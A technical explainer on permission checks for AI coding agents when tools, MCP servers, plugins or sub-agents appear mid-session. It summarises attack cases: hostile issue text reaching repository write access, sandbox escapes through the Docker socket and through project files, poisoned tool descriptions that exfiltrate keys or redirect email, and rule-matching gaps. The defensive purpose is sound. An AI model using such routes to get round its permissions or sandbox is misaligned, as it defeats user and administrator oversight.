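# Permission checks for AI agent tools, plugins and sub-agents opened after a session begins

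## What an agent session is, and what can be added to it

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or calling web services, and chooses each next step based on the last result. The user or an administrator usually limits these actions with permission rules before the work starts. But an agent can gain new abilities while it works. A connected service may offer an extra operation, the user may install a plugin, or the agent may start a second agent to do part of the job. Any of these can reach files, accounts or networks that nobody considered when writing the rules.

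A session is one continuous run of an agent, from its start to its end or resumption. The session policy is the set of permission rules in force at a given moment, including every change since the start. Privilege escalation occurs when something added after the session starts can use a permission that the session policy did not grant, whether an attacker arranged it or a programmer forgot a check.

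### How model output becomes a tool call

A language model only produces output, and a program called the harness acts on it. The harness builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and applies any permission rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. A harness can work without permission checks. The smallest one in the study has roughly 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the command line, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools and a full permission system.

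A tool is a named operation that the model can ask the harness to carry out. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own". A call goes through a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message together with definitions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request. It holds an identifier, the name of a tool, say `run_tests`, and the arguments, say the folder to test.
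3. The harness reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the result attached.
5. The model makes another request, or answers in plain text and the loop ends.

A permission check fits naturally between the second step and the third. If the check fails, the harness returns a rejection message in place of the result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The permission rules therefore need to cover alternative approaches too.

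Some tools never pass through this loop. The model provider can run web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the work is usually finished before the harness receives the response. In that case, the harness can't check the call before it runs, so it has to decide whether to allow the tool when it chooses which tools to enable in its request.

### Where rules and approvals act

Take a session in which an agent reviews a colleague's code change. It starts with this policy:

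| Tool | What it does | Policy at the start |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, `search` | Read and search the project's files | Allowed |
| `run_tests` | Runs the project's test programs | Allowed |
| `edit_file` | Changes files in the project | Allowed |
| `git_commit` | Records changes in the version history | Needs the user's approval |
| `web_fetch` | Downloads a web page | Denied |
| `deploy` | Releases the software to live servers | No rule: the tool exists on the machine, but nobody gave it to the session |

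The session is also connected to an issue tracker, where the team records bugs and requests. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a harness list and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. The issue-tracker server offers three tools, and the user has approved all three.

Claude Code has the same three outcomes of allow, ask and deny. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Docker's *Permissions* documents another agent runtime, which checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. A call that matched both an allow rule and an ask rule would prompt the user in Claude Code but run without a prompt in Docker's runtime.

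Rules are only part of the decision. For applications built on Claude Code, Anthropic lists six steps:

1. Hooks run. A hook is a command or function that the harness runs automatically at a set point, and one set to run before tool calls can block a call.
2. A matching deny rule stops the call, even if a hook approved it.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call to the last step for confirmation.
4. The permission mode applies. This is a setting for the whole session; one mode approves file edits, another approves almost everything.
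5. A matching allow rule approves the call.
6. Whatever is left goes to the approval callback, a function in the host application that can put the question to the user.

If the permission mode or an allow rule approves a call, the call never reaches the callback, so any check a programmer has put there silently does not run.

User approvals also differ in how long they last. In Claude Code, a user can approve a single action, or approve file modifications for the rest of the session. A lasting approval of a shell command adds a rule to a settings file, which changes the policy for the current session and for future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

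The harness enforces all this, not the model. A prompt instruction such as "do not use the network" affects what the model attempts, but not which calls the harness will run. The harness's rules also have a gap. In the code-review session, `run_tests` executes whatever the test files contain, and `edit_file` can change those files, so denying `web_fetch` does not by itself block network access. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in Claude Code, where a deny rule on a folder stops the file tools and recognised shell commands from writing there, but not a script that opens the files itself. Closing the gap requires a sandbox, in which the operating system enforces limits on files, network and processes regardless of what the program tries to do.

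### What can appear after the start

The table above describes minute zero. From then on the session can acquire:

- A new tool from a server that is already connected, which MCP lets the server announce while the session runs. An existing tool can also change its description or its behaviour.
- A new server, with a whole set of tools and often its own credentials for some outside service.
- A plugin, an installable bundle that can add tools, hooks, instructions or definitions of further agents. A plugin with a hook in it puts new code at the first of the six steps, inside the machinery that makes the decisions.
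- A settings file. Claude Code looks for these in several places, and the place determines who the setting applies to. Teams can keep permission settings under version control along with the code, so in a code review a changed settings file may well arrive with the branch under review.
- A sub-agent, that is, an agent started by another agent (its parent) to do part of the work. It may have its own instructions and its own list of tools.
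- An old session that someone resumes, or a scheduled task that starts with no user present. Resuming in Claude Code brings back the full conversation, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. The circumstances in which the user said yes to something may be long gone.

Adding a tool to an agent's session is different from granting permission to use it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes availability, which is what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which is what it is permitted to invoke. Products can make this distinction less clear. An allow list in Claude Code approves the listed tools in advance but does not hide the others from the model. If the model calls an unlisted tool that needs approval, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In the most permissive mode, the call runs, with a few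 exceptions.

### Principles from older systems

The problem is older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discussed time-sharing machines, on which many users shared one computer, and proposed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Two of these principles matter most here.

Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the part of the paper that sets out this principle, draws three consequences. First, checks must cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. Second, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Third, designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update everything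 it remembered when authority changes. For an agent, the first consequence covers resumed sessions. The second applies to every channel, meaning any path by which a request reaches a tool, such as a pipe between two local programs, a web request or a message from another agent. The third applies to every "don't ask again" approval.

Least privilege is the principle that each program and user should hold only the permissions needed for the job. It limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of suspects when somebody misuses a permission. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is that access is denied by default, so a designer has to justify each permission rather than each refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because an error in a mechanism that grants access tends to block someone, who complains, while an error in a mechanism that excludes access tends to let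 someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Both principles are harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires, but an agent chooses its plan as it works, and two plans for the same task can need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang define *G* as the set of permissions granted and *A*(π) as the set that a plan π requires. In their formulation, the agent should look for a plan that does the task well enough and needs only permissions it already has, so that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. A tool added mid-session makes new plans possible, and some of them will need permissions outside *G*. Complete mediation is harder because one call can trigger effects in other tools, agents and outside services, beyond the point where the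 harness checked it.

Checking every request is still not enough if the check considers the wrong party's permissions. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a time-sharing company. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to any file in its own directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

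Every check ran, but the compiler held permissions from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. When someone who lacks a permission causes a component that legitimately holds it to use it on their behalf, that component is a confused deputy. Hardy traces the fault to the moment the staff added the licence; until then, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler uses that ticket for debugging output and its own ticket for statistics, so the two cannot get mixed up. An MCP server that holds its own credentials and takes requests from several agents is in much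 the same position as the compiler.

The remaining concept is the gap between time of check and time of use, in which something can change after a system approves a request but before it acts on it. The permission may change, as when a user withdraws approval for a message that is already in a queue. Or the permission may stay the same while what it covers changes. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments remain the same, so that approval of the old behaviour appears to cover the new one. Checking again at the moment of use narrows the gap. One system in their survey, ZTAC, identifies the target before it decides, then confirms at use that the operation reaches the same target.

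### Three events in the code-review session

At minute 10 the issue-tracker server adds a fourth tool, `create_webhook`. A webhook is a standing instruction to a web service to send data to a chosen address whenever some event occurs. The user approved the server's first three tools but does not know about the fourth, which raises the question of whether approval of a server's tools extends to tools it adds later. An existing rule may already settle this, since Claude Code accepts allow rules that match every tool from a named server, and such a rule would also match the new tool. A second question is whether the check should compare tools' names or their effects, because the session policy denies `web_fetch`, but `create_webhook` could also send information out to the web.

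At minute 20 the agent starts a sub-agent to investigate a failing test. The sub-agent's definition file lists four tools: `read_file`, `run_tests`, `web_fetch` and `deploy`. The parent agent may use only the first two. The session policy denies `web_fetch` and doesn't mention `deploy`. It is unclear from this whether the definition file requests permissions or grants them. Security engineers use the word "attenuation" for passing on permissions so that the receiver has the same ones or fewer, and products differ in how far their sub-agents follow this. Since no rule forbids `deploy`, the sub-agent might get it, and the parent could then ask the sub-agent to release software to live servers without having permission to do so directly.

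At minute 30 the user withdraws `run_tests`. In current versions of Claude Code, a rule that the user changes while the agent is working applies from the next tool call, so the withdrawal covers the parent's next request. But the sub-agent received its tools ten minutes ago and may have a test run in progress. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma for a file whose owner revokes access while somebody is using it. Letting that person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised the contents are sensitive, but cutting them off at once may be severely disruptive. How far does the withdrawal reach, and what should happen to work that has already begun?

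## Choosing where the permission check is made

A permission check can be made when the harness registers a tool, adding it to the list of operations it can run, or when it puts the tool's definition into the model's context. It can also be made when the harness receives the model's request and runs the tool, or when the tool's file and network operations pass through the operating system. The choice determines which later additions the check covers, because each point provides different information. At registration, the model has not yet sent any arguments. In the operating system, a write to a file looks much the same whichever tool caused it.

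### At registration

Suppose the harness in the code-review session checks permissions only at registration. When the issue-tracker server announces `create_webhook` at minute 10, the harness doesn't find the name on its list of approved tools, so it doesn't register the tool. The same check can stop a new server or a plugin's tools, if they all go through the same registration code. The check runs once per tool, so it takes almost no time. For web search and other tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, registration is also the last point where the harness can block them.

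A registration check stores an answer and relies on it later, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to distrust. If the user withdraws permission for `run_tests` 30 minutes into the session, the tool is already on the list and no further check takes place. The check also happens before the arguments of any call are known, so approving `read_file` for source files also approves it for the user's private keys.

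A tool may also change. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) includes among its threats the "rug pull", in which an MCP server behaves well until the user trusts it, then alters a tool's description to mislead the model. The paper also prints code from a maps server whose tool descriptions look ordinary but which sends its requests to an address that doesn't belong to the mapping service. A check that reads only names and descriptions would pass that server.

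### What the model can see

A harness can register a tool and still leave it out of the model's context. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool, such as `Bash` (the tool for shell commands), removes that tool from the context. A deny rule with a pattern in parentheses, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool in the context and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

Wildcards extend this to tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a deny rule use `mcp__*` to match every tool from every MCP server, which would cover a server that connects halfway through the session. An allow rule can use a wildcard only after the name of a particular server, so a user can approve unseen tools only from servers they have named. Claude Code skips an allow rule that consists of `mcp__*` alone.

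Hiding a tool saves the model from wasting steps on calls that would fail, but hiding alone doesn't stop the model from calling it. A definition the model saw earlier remains in the conversation, and the model can also produce a tool's name from memory or from a file it has read. If the harness runs any registered tool the model names, it will run the hidden one. Claude Code blocks denied tools as well as hiding them. If the user adds a deny rule for a whole tool during the session, the block applies from the model's next tool call.

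Matching tools by name is also difficult because two tools with different names can do the same thing. In Cowork sessions in Anthropic's desktop app, the model runs shell commands through a tool called `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of `Bash`. Claude Code applies a deny rule for the whole `Bash` tool to this tool too, but never applies a `Bash` allow rule to it. This is sensible, but somebody at Anthropic had to know about the substitute and link the two tools. No such link exists between `create_webhook` and the denied `web_fetch`.

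### At each call

A check that runs between the model's request and the tool has the most information available: the tool's name, the arguments and the current policy. It treats tools added during the session the same way as those present at the start. But every route to the tool has to pass through the check, and one route in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, bypassed it.

Gemini CLI has a `--yolo` mode that approves every tool call without asking the user. Its settings file can also hold an allowlist, for example one that lets the shell tool run only `echo`. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the copy of Google's advisory in a public database of software flaws, reports that `--yolo` mode ignored the list's detailed entries, so a list that permitted only `echo` in effect permitted any command. This mattered most to people who ran the agent unattended on GitHub to sort incoming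 issues, which anyone can write. Google recommended a strict allowlist for that use. From version 0.39.1 on, Gemini CLI checks the allowlist in `--yolo` mode too.

The fault Google confirmed is that the mode that switched off the prompts also switched off the list. There is no evidence in the advisory that the old code checked the list at registration and then skipped it at execution.

CVE-2026-12537 is a different flaw from the allowlist one, although its record links to the same advisory and version 0.39.1 fixed both. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes a fault in the part of Gemini CLI that launches its container. A crafted settings file in the project folder could make that launcher run commands on the host machine before the sandbox started. In *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026), Lisichkin of Pillar Security, who found the allowlist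 flaw, also treats the two as separate findings by different people.

Lisichkin reported his finding on 16 April 2026, and Google published the advisory eight days later. His team showed that text in a public issue could lead, through several steps, to write access to Gemini CLI's own source code. They demonstrated the full route in copies of Google's workflows after relaxing the agent's instructions, so this is evidence that an attack was possible, not that one took place. Google's engineers had kept the repository's access token out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step in the workflow had saved it to disk. Even with the fix, an allowlist that permits any file-reading command would still expose the token. Lisichkin recommends turning off the setting that saves it.

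Claude Code behaves much as Gemini CLI did before the fix, and Anthropic documents this as intended. In `bypassPermissions`, its most permissive mode, Claude Code approves shell commands and file edits even when the allow list contains only `Read`. Anyone who configures an agent therefore needs to know whether their product's allow list limits the agent to the listed tools or just lets it use them without asking.

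Anthropic offers two ways to get closer to the first meaning. Deny rules apply even in `bypassPermissions` mode, but someone has to write a rule that matches the new tool. The `dontAsk` mode refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, so an unlisted tool fails if it needs approval. Calls that need no approval still run, including read-only shell commands and the call that starts a sub-agent.

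#### How Claude Code evaluates a command

The order of deny, ask and allow is easiest to follow with a command that has several parts. Take a session with these rules:

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Deny | `Bash(git push *)` |
| Ask | `Bash(git commit *)` |
| Allow | `Bash(npm test *)` |

The model requests `npm test && git commit -m "fix"`, which runs the tests and then records the change if they pass. Claude Code splits the line into two commands. Neither matches the deny rule, but the second matches the ask rule, so the user gets a prompt even though the allow rule covers the first. If the line had also contained `git push origin main`, Claude Code would have refused all of it. One command is enough to trigger a deny or ask rule for the whole line, so a line runs without a prompt only if every command in it is acceptable on its own. Claude Code also looks for such matches inside loops and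 nested commands, and it ignores certain prefixes, such as `timeout 30`, when it compares a command with a rule.

Even so, Claude Code only compares the text of the rule with the text of the command. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". The deny rule above doesn't match a push that has an option between `git` and `push`. A pattern intended to limit a download program to one website misses other ways of writing the same request. Allow rules can also permit too much. If a rule allows a program whose job is to run other programs, it also allows whatever that program runs, unless Claude Code recognizes the program and checks the command inside it.

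OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a related fault, which OpenAI patched in version 0.95.0. Codex kept a list of commands it considered safe to run without approval, and judged a Git command by its name, although some of that command's options had side effects. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe the fault in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series of reports from Pillar Security, and argue that a policy has to consider the whole invocation, including its arguments, the folder it runs in and the configuration it will read. This is good advice but hard to follow for a general-purpose shell, because the harness would need to know how every program interprets its options.

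Claude Code can check paths more exactly in its own file tools because they take the path as a separate argument. If a path goes through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), an allow rule applies only if it matches both the path the model gave and the real location, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the check, which narrows the gap between time of check and time of use.

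Hooks run before any of these rules, so a programmer's own check belongs in a hook, where its refusal holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode. On a personal machine, however, installing a plugin can weaken these protections, because a plugin can contain a mod, a component that answers permission checks after the hooks have run. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked if the machine has no managed settings, which are rules that an administrator deploys, and the user has not signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

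#### Progent

The rules so far come from people, who cannot anticipate every task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose letting a language model write the rules while ordinary code enforces them. Their system sits between an agent and its tools:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. It has read no outside content at this stage.
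2. For each call, the code compares the tool's name and arguments with the policy, taking forbid rules before allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and returns an error message, so that the agent can try something else.
3. After a call, a language model decides whether the policy may need an update. It sees the request but not the result, which might contain planted instructions. If it decides that an update may be needed, a model drafts a new policy, this time with the result in view.
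4. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the old and new policies. It determines whether the new one allows any call that the old one did not.

The comparison in the last step has an exact definition. Write *allowed*(*P*) for the set of all calls that a policy *P* permits. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*allowed*(*P*′) ⊆ *allowed*(*P*)

and an expansion otherwise. A draft that removes nine tools and adds one is therefore an expansion. Progent applies narrowings at once and holds expansions for approval. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses everything. Between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same, and Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if planted instructions fool the model that drafts the update, because the solver's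 comparison doesn't depend on that model's judgement.

A user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other messages and posting a summary to a chat service, so the second policy is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's chat name, the third policy restricts posts to that name, and Progent applies it without approval. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, permission to send email would be another expansion and would need approval.

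Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. They measured how often the planted instruction succeeded:

| Benchmark | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user in these tests by having the approver accept every expansion. The improvement therefore came from narrow rules and the code that enforces them, not from refused approvals. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. The approval step would add protection only if the approver sometimes refused. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo required approval, so this step need not interrupt people often. The agent and the policy writer were both GPT-4o, which is now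 old, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents.

These numbers don't measure how Progent treats a tool that arrives mid-session, but its behaviour can be inferred from its design. No rule mentions `create_webhook`, so Progent would block it, and a rule to allow it would be an expansion. A tool that keeps its name and arguments but changes its behaviour would pass the check, because the policy describes only names and arguments. Progent also doesn't defend against attacks that use only the calls the task already requires.

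An organisation can add fixed rules that rank above the generated ones. Whatever these forbid stays forbidden, regardless of what the model later writes.

### Beneath the harness

An operating-system sandbox limits a process (a running program). Any program that process starts, called a child process, inherits the limits, as do any programs the child starts. If the harness runs `run_tests` in a sandbox with no network access, a test file that tries to open a connection fails, even if the agent has only just written the file or the command looked harmless. The sandbox also applies its limits to new scripts, newly installed packages and unusual spellings of a command, none of which has to go through registration.

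However, the sandbox has no information about tools or intentions. It can prevent writes outside the project folder, but it can't distinguish a commit the user approved from one the user would have rejected if both write to the same files.

In Claude Code, the sandbox covers the commands that the shell tools run and their child processes, while the built-in file tools depend on permission rules. A rule that allows `web_fetch`-style access to a named domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's permitted network destinations, so shell commands can reach it too. By default, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if an ask rule names the whole `Bash` tool, because Anthropic regards the sandbox as a substitute for that prompt. Turning on the sandbox can therefore reduce the number of prompts, which may surprise users who turned it on for safety. A narrower ask rule, such as one for `git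 push`, still triggers a prompt.

#### MCP servers outside the sandbox

A process inherits sandbox restrictions only from the process that started it. A local MCP server is usually started by the harness rather than by a sandboxed shell command, so a sandbox around the shell doesn't restrict the issue-tracker server. Bühler and colleagues note that in practice many servers run with all of the agent's operating-system privileges and no isolation. The MCP standard leaves enforcement to the host application.

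The AgentBound system gives each server its own limits. A manifest, modelled on an Android app's permission list, lists the files, network addresses and secrets the server needs. An enforcement engine then runs the server in an isolated environment with access to only those resources. The server's code doesn't have to change.

To see whether the manifests were practical, Bühler and colleagues generated them automatically from the source code of the 296 most popular MCP servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Those who replied confirmed that the permission vocabulary covered everything their servers needed, and 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes. In tests with several malicious servers, the engine blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

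The accuracy figure depends on which developers chose to answer. It also measures whether a manifest matches what a server does, not what the server should do. A manifest generated from a malicious server's code could list the access the attack requires, so someone still has to read it before accepting it.

Because the limits apply to the server's process, they cover any tool the server adds later. An added tool could not read the user's private keys if the manifest didn't include the folder that holds them, and the maps server could not reach its undeclared address. `create_webhook` is harder to stop because it makes the issue tracker, which the manifest has to allow, send out data from the tracker's own machines. That traffic never passes through a sandbox on the user's computer. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent misuse within the permitted access. Only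 a check on the tool itself, at registration or at the call, would catch `create_webhook`.

#### Services that are already running

The sandbox also doesn't cover programs that were running before the agent started, and a sandboxed process may be able to get one of them to act on its behalf. A common example is Docker Desktop, which runs software in containers. Its background service has broad access to the user's files and receives requests from other programs through a socket, a local connection point.

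Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, tested the coding agents Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI on macOS. All three used sandbox profiles that deny everything except listed operations. With network access switched on, each sandbox let the agent reach Docker's socket, and Docker could then give the agent read and write access to the user's home directory. Docker was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the sandbox checked what the agent's own process did but not what Docker did at the agent's request.

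The vendors reached different conclusions:

- Cursor accepted the report and fixed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives version 3.0.0 as the fix and carries a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. It adds the condition that the user had installed a further Docker-related tool, the Dev Containers CLI.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. Its reviewers said that the current permission system denies access to such sockets unless the active profile explicitly allows it.
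- The Gemini CLI team did not regard it as a bug, because the documentation already describes the risk.

The overview by Cohen and colleagues marks the issue as fixed for all three products, but the detailed report describes a fix only from Cursor. OpenAI's position is reasonable if the default holds in the version a team runs, which is easy to test. A warning in the documentation, by contrast, leaves users to block the route themselves. The answer for all three products is to keep Docker's socket out of the agent's reach unless the task needs it.

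An agent can also escape its sandbox without making a direct request. In almost all of Pillar's cases, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it. In one case, Cursor's Python extension, which ran without a sandbox, executed an interpreter that the agent had modified inside the project folder. Cursor has also fixed this. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, so it benefits if people consider them important, but the vendors' patches support several of its findings. Project settings files need particular protection because many programs treat them as instructions.

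The sandbox must also be in place early enough. In CVE-2026-12537, the settings file took effect while Gemini CLI was still preparing its container, so even a perfect container would not have helped.

### Which layers to build first, and what they cost

No single layer handles all three events in the code-review session. A team with limited time should build them in this order:

1. Check every call against the current policy, and refuse any call that no rule covers. This comes first because it is the only layer that sees arguments and also covers tools on remote servers. The price is that legitimate work sometimes stops. Google warned that some automated workflows might fail silently after the Gemini CLI fix, until their owners corrected the allowlists. A system like Progent reduces the work of writing rules but adds calls to a language model, and somebody has to answer the requests for expansion.

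2. Put shell commands and every local MCP server in a sandbox, start it before the harness reads anything from the project folder, and keep the sockets of privileged services outside it. If the agent can run code at all, this layer is as necessary as the first. AgentBound's results suggest that the running cost is small and that most of the effort goes into setup, since about one in five of the reviewed manifests needed correction. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends containers that are read-only by default, with a list of permitted network addresses and caps on processor, memory and disk use. It compares containers on the user's machine, which respond faster but are harder to manage, with containers on central infrastructure, which are easier to monitor and update. A mixed arrangement keeps trusted servers local and runs the others remotely. Agents that need Docker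 for their work will require an exception, and it should be a deliberate one.

3. Decide at registration whether to admit each new server and tool. This gives the user a chance to reject `create_webhook` before the model ever asks for it. The cost is an interruption whenever a server changes its list, and users who see many such prompts may start approving them without reading. For tools that run on the model provider's servers, this step moves to the top.

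4. Hide the tools that the session will never need. This takes one rule per tool or server and leaves more room in the model's context. It comes last because the earlier layers should already refuse the calls. It also has a drawback for unusual tasks: a model that doesn't know `deploy` exists cannot ask the user for permission to use it.

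## Admitting tools that appear or change during a session

A harness must discover `create_webhook` before it can decide whether to admit it. As an MCP client, it does this by asking the server for its list of tools. The protocol's two latest versions, dated 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026, handle changes to this list differently, and a harness may connect to servers that use either.

### Listing tools under the 2025 version

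The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) sets out this exchange:

1. The server declares that it offers tools. It can add `listChanged: true`, which means that it will announce changes to its list.
2. The harness sends a `tools/list` request.
3. The server returns its tool definitions. If there are many, it returns one page and a cursor, a marker that the harness sends back to get the next page.
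4. When the list changes, the server should send the notification `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
5. The harness sends `tools/list` again.

Each tool definition contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. It can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data.

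The notification carries no details about the change. In the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library, a server sends the same message whether it registers a tool, rewrites a tool's description or disables it. According to the C# library's documentation (*Class ToolsCapability*), the notification also covers tools that a server adds, removes or modifies. The harness therefore has to fetch the whole tool list and work out what changed. It also can't rely on receiving the notification, because the specification only recommends that servers send it, and a malicious server can change a description without doing so.

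### What changed in July 2026

The new version became final on 28 July 2026, and the project updated its TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries the same day, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026). PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) gives the same date and dates the release candidate to 21 May, so articles published between those dates may describe a draft.

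This version has no opening handshake and no protocol-level session, and a harness that wants to hear about changes now has to subscribe. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes how:

1. The harness sends a `subscriptions/listen` request that includes `toolsListChanged: true`. The server keeps the response open as a stream.
2. The server acknowledges the request and lists the types of notification it will send. It leaves out any type it doesn't support, so the harness should compare this list with its request.
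3. When its tools change, the server sends the same `list_changed` notification as before, labelled with the subscription's identifier.
4. The harness fetches the list again.

A server must not send types of notification that the harness did not request. If a developer moves a harness to the new version and forgets to make it subscribe, the harness will therefore get no notifications. Subscriptions also end when a connection drops. With a local server, the harness must then subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. The harness is not notified of changes made while it was disconnected, so it should fetch the list after every reconnection.

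The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also sets stricter rules for the list itself. A server's list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, but it may change over time and may depend on the credentials that come with the request. If a server follows these rules, an administrator who reviews its list sees the same tools as any user with the same permissions. A malicious server can break them. The list can also grow without a server update when the user signs in with wider permissions, and the harness should treat the extra tools as new.

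Finally, each list now comes with two fields about caching, which means keeping a copy to avoid fetching it again. The field `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which the harness may consider the list fresh. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines a list as fresh while

*now* < *t*<sub>received</sub> + *ttlMs*

With a value of 300,000, a list stays fresh for five minutes. This is only a hint, since the server may change its tools sooner. A change notification makes the cached copy stale at once. The other field, `cacheScope`, determines who may reuse the copy. A cache may reuse a `private` list only for requests with the same authorisation, but a gateway that serves many users may give them all the same copy of a `public` list.

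Servers built with the Python library send a `ttlMs` of 0 and a `cacheScope` of `private` by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. With those defaults, the harness should treat every list as stale as soon as it arrives.

A cached tool list delays the discovery of a change, but the delay does little harm by itself because the model's context still has the definition that the user approved. The danger is that a new definition enters the context without review, or that the server's code no longer does what the old definition describes.

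When a tool list spans several pages, the harness caches each page separately, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the server changes its tools between two page requests, a tool can appear twice or not at all. Before deciding what to admit, a harness should fetch the list again from the first page, as the specification recommends for anyone who needs a consistent copy.

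### Rug pulls

A tool's description needs as much scrutiny as its code, because someone can hide instructions to the model in it. The security company Invariant Labs named this "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The model reads the whole description, while the user typically sees a simplified version.

The company ran two experiments with the coding agent Cursor. In one, a poisoned description of a tool for adding numbers led the agent to read the user's private keys and send them to the server as an argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument. The other experiment combined a malicious server with a trusted one that offered an email tool. The malicious server's description led the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

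Both descriptions were malicious from the start. Invariant Labs also warned of rug pulls, in which the description changes only after approval, but neither experiment tested one. The experiments do show how much damage a changed description could do once the model has read it.

In the email experiment, the attacker's tool could influence the agent without the agent ever calling it, so asking the user for permission when the model calls `create_webhook` would be too late to stop a poisoned description. The harness has to keep a new or changed tool definition out of the model's context until somebody has approved it.

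*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, uses "rug pull" more broadly, for any malicious change to an approved tool's functions, data access or permission needs. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the matches. *ETDI* attributes this weakness to clients that approve a tool by name, or for one session, and don't compare its full definition with the approved one on later calls.

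There is little evidence of such attacks outside research. PolicyLayer (2026), a security vendor, found no publicly named victim as of April 2026, though it excluded the postmark-mcp case, which it classed as a compromised package. The check is still worth building because it takes little effort, and a silent change would leave few traces for a victim to report.

### The admission procedure

Invariant Labs recommended that clients "pin" tools, which means storing a hash of each approved definition and comparing later versions with it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. With a standard function such as SHA-256, even a one-letter change gives a different fingerprint. A harness can build this into an admission procedure:

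1. Fetch the complete list at the start of the session, after each notification or reconnection, and whenever the cached list has expired and the harness needs it again.
2. Normalise each definition. The same definition can arrive with different spacing or with its fields in a different order, and these differences would change the hash. RFC 8785, an internet standard for writing JSON data in one fixed form, removes them.
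3. Hash the result and look up the approved hash for that server and tool name.
4. If the hashes differ, or no approved hash exists, classify the difference.
5. Keep the tool, ask the user or block it. Only then update the model's context.

For a definition *d* of a tool named *n* from server *s*, the comparison uses

*h*(*d*) = SHA-256(*normalise*(*d*))

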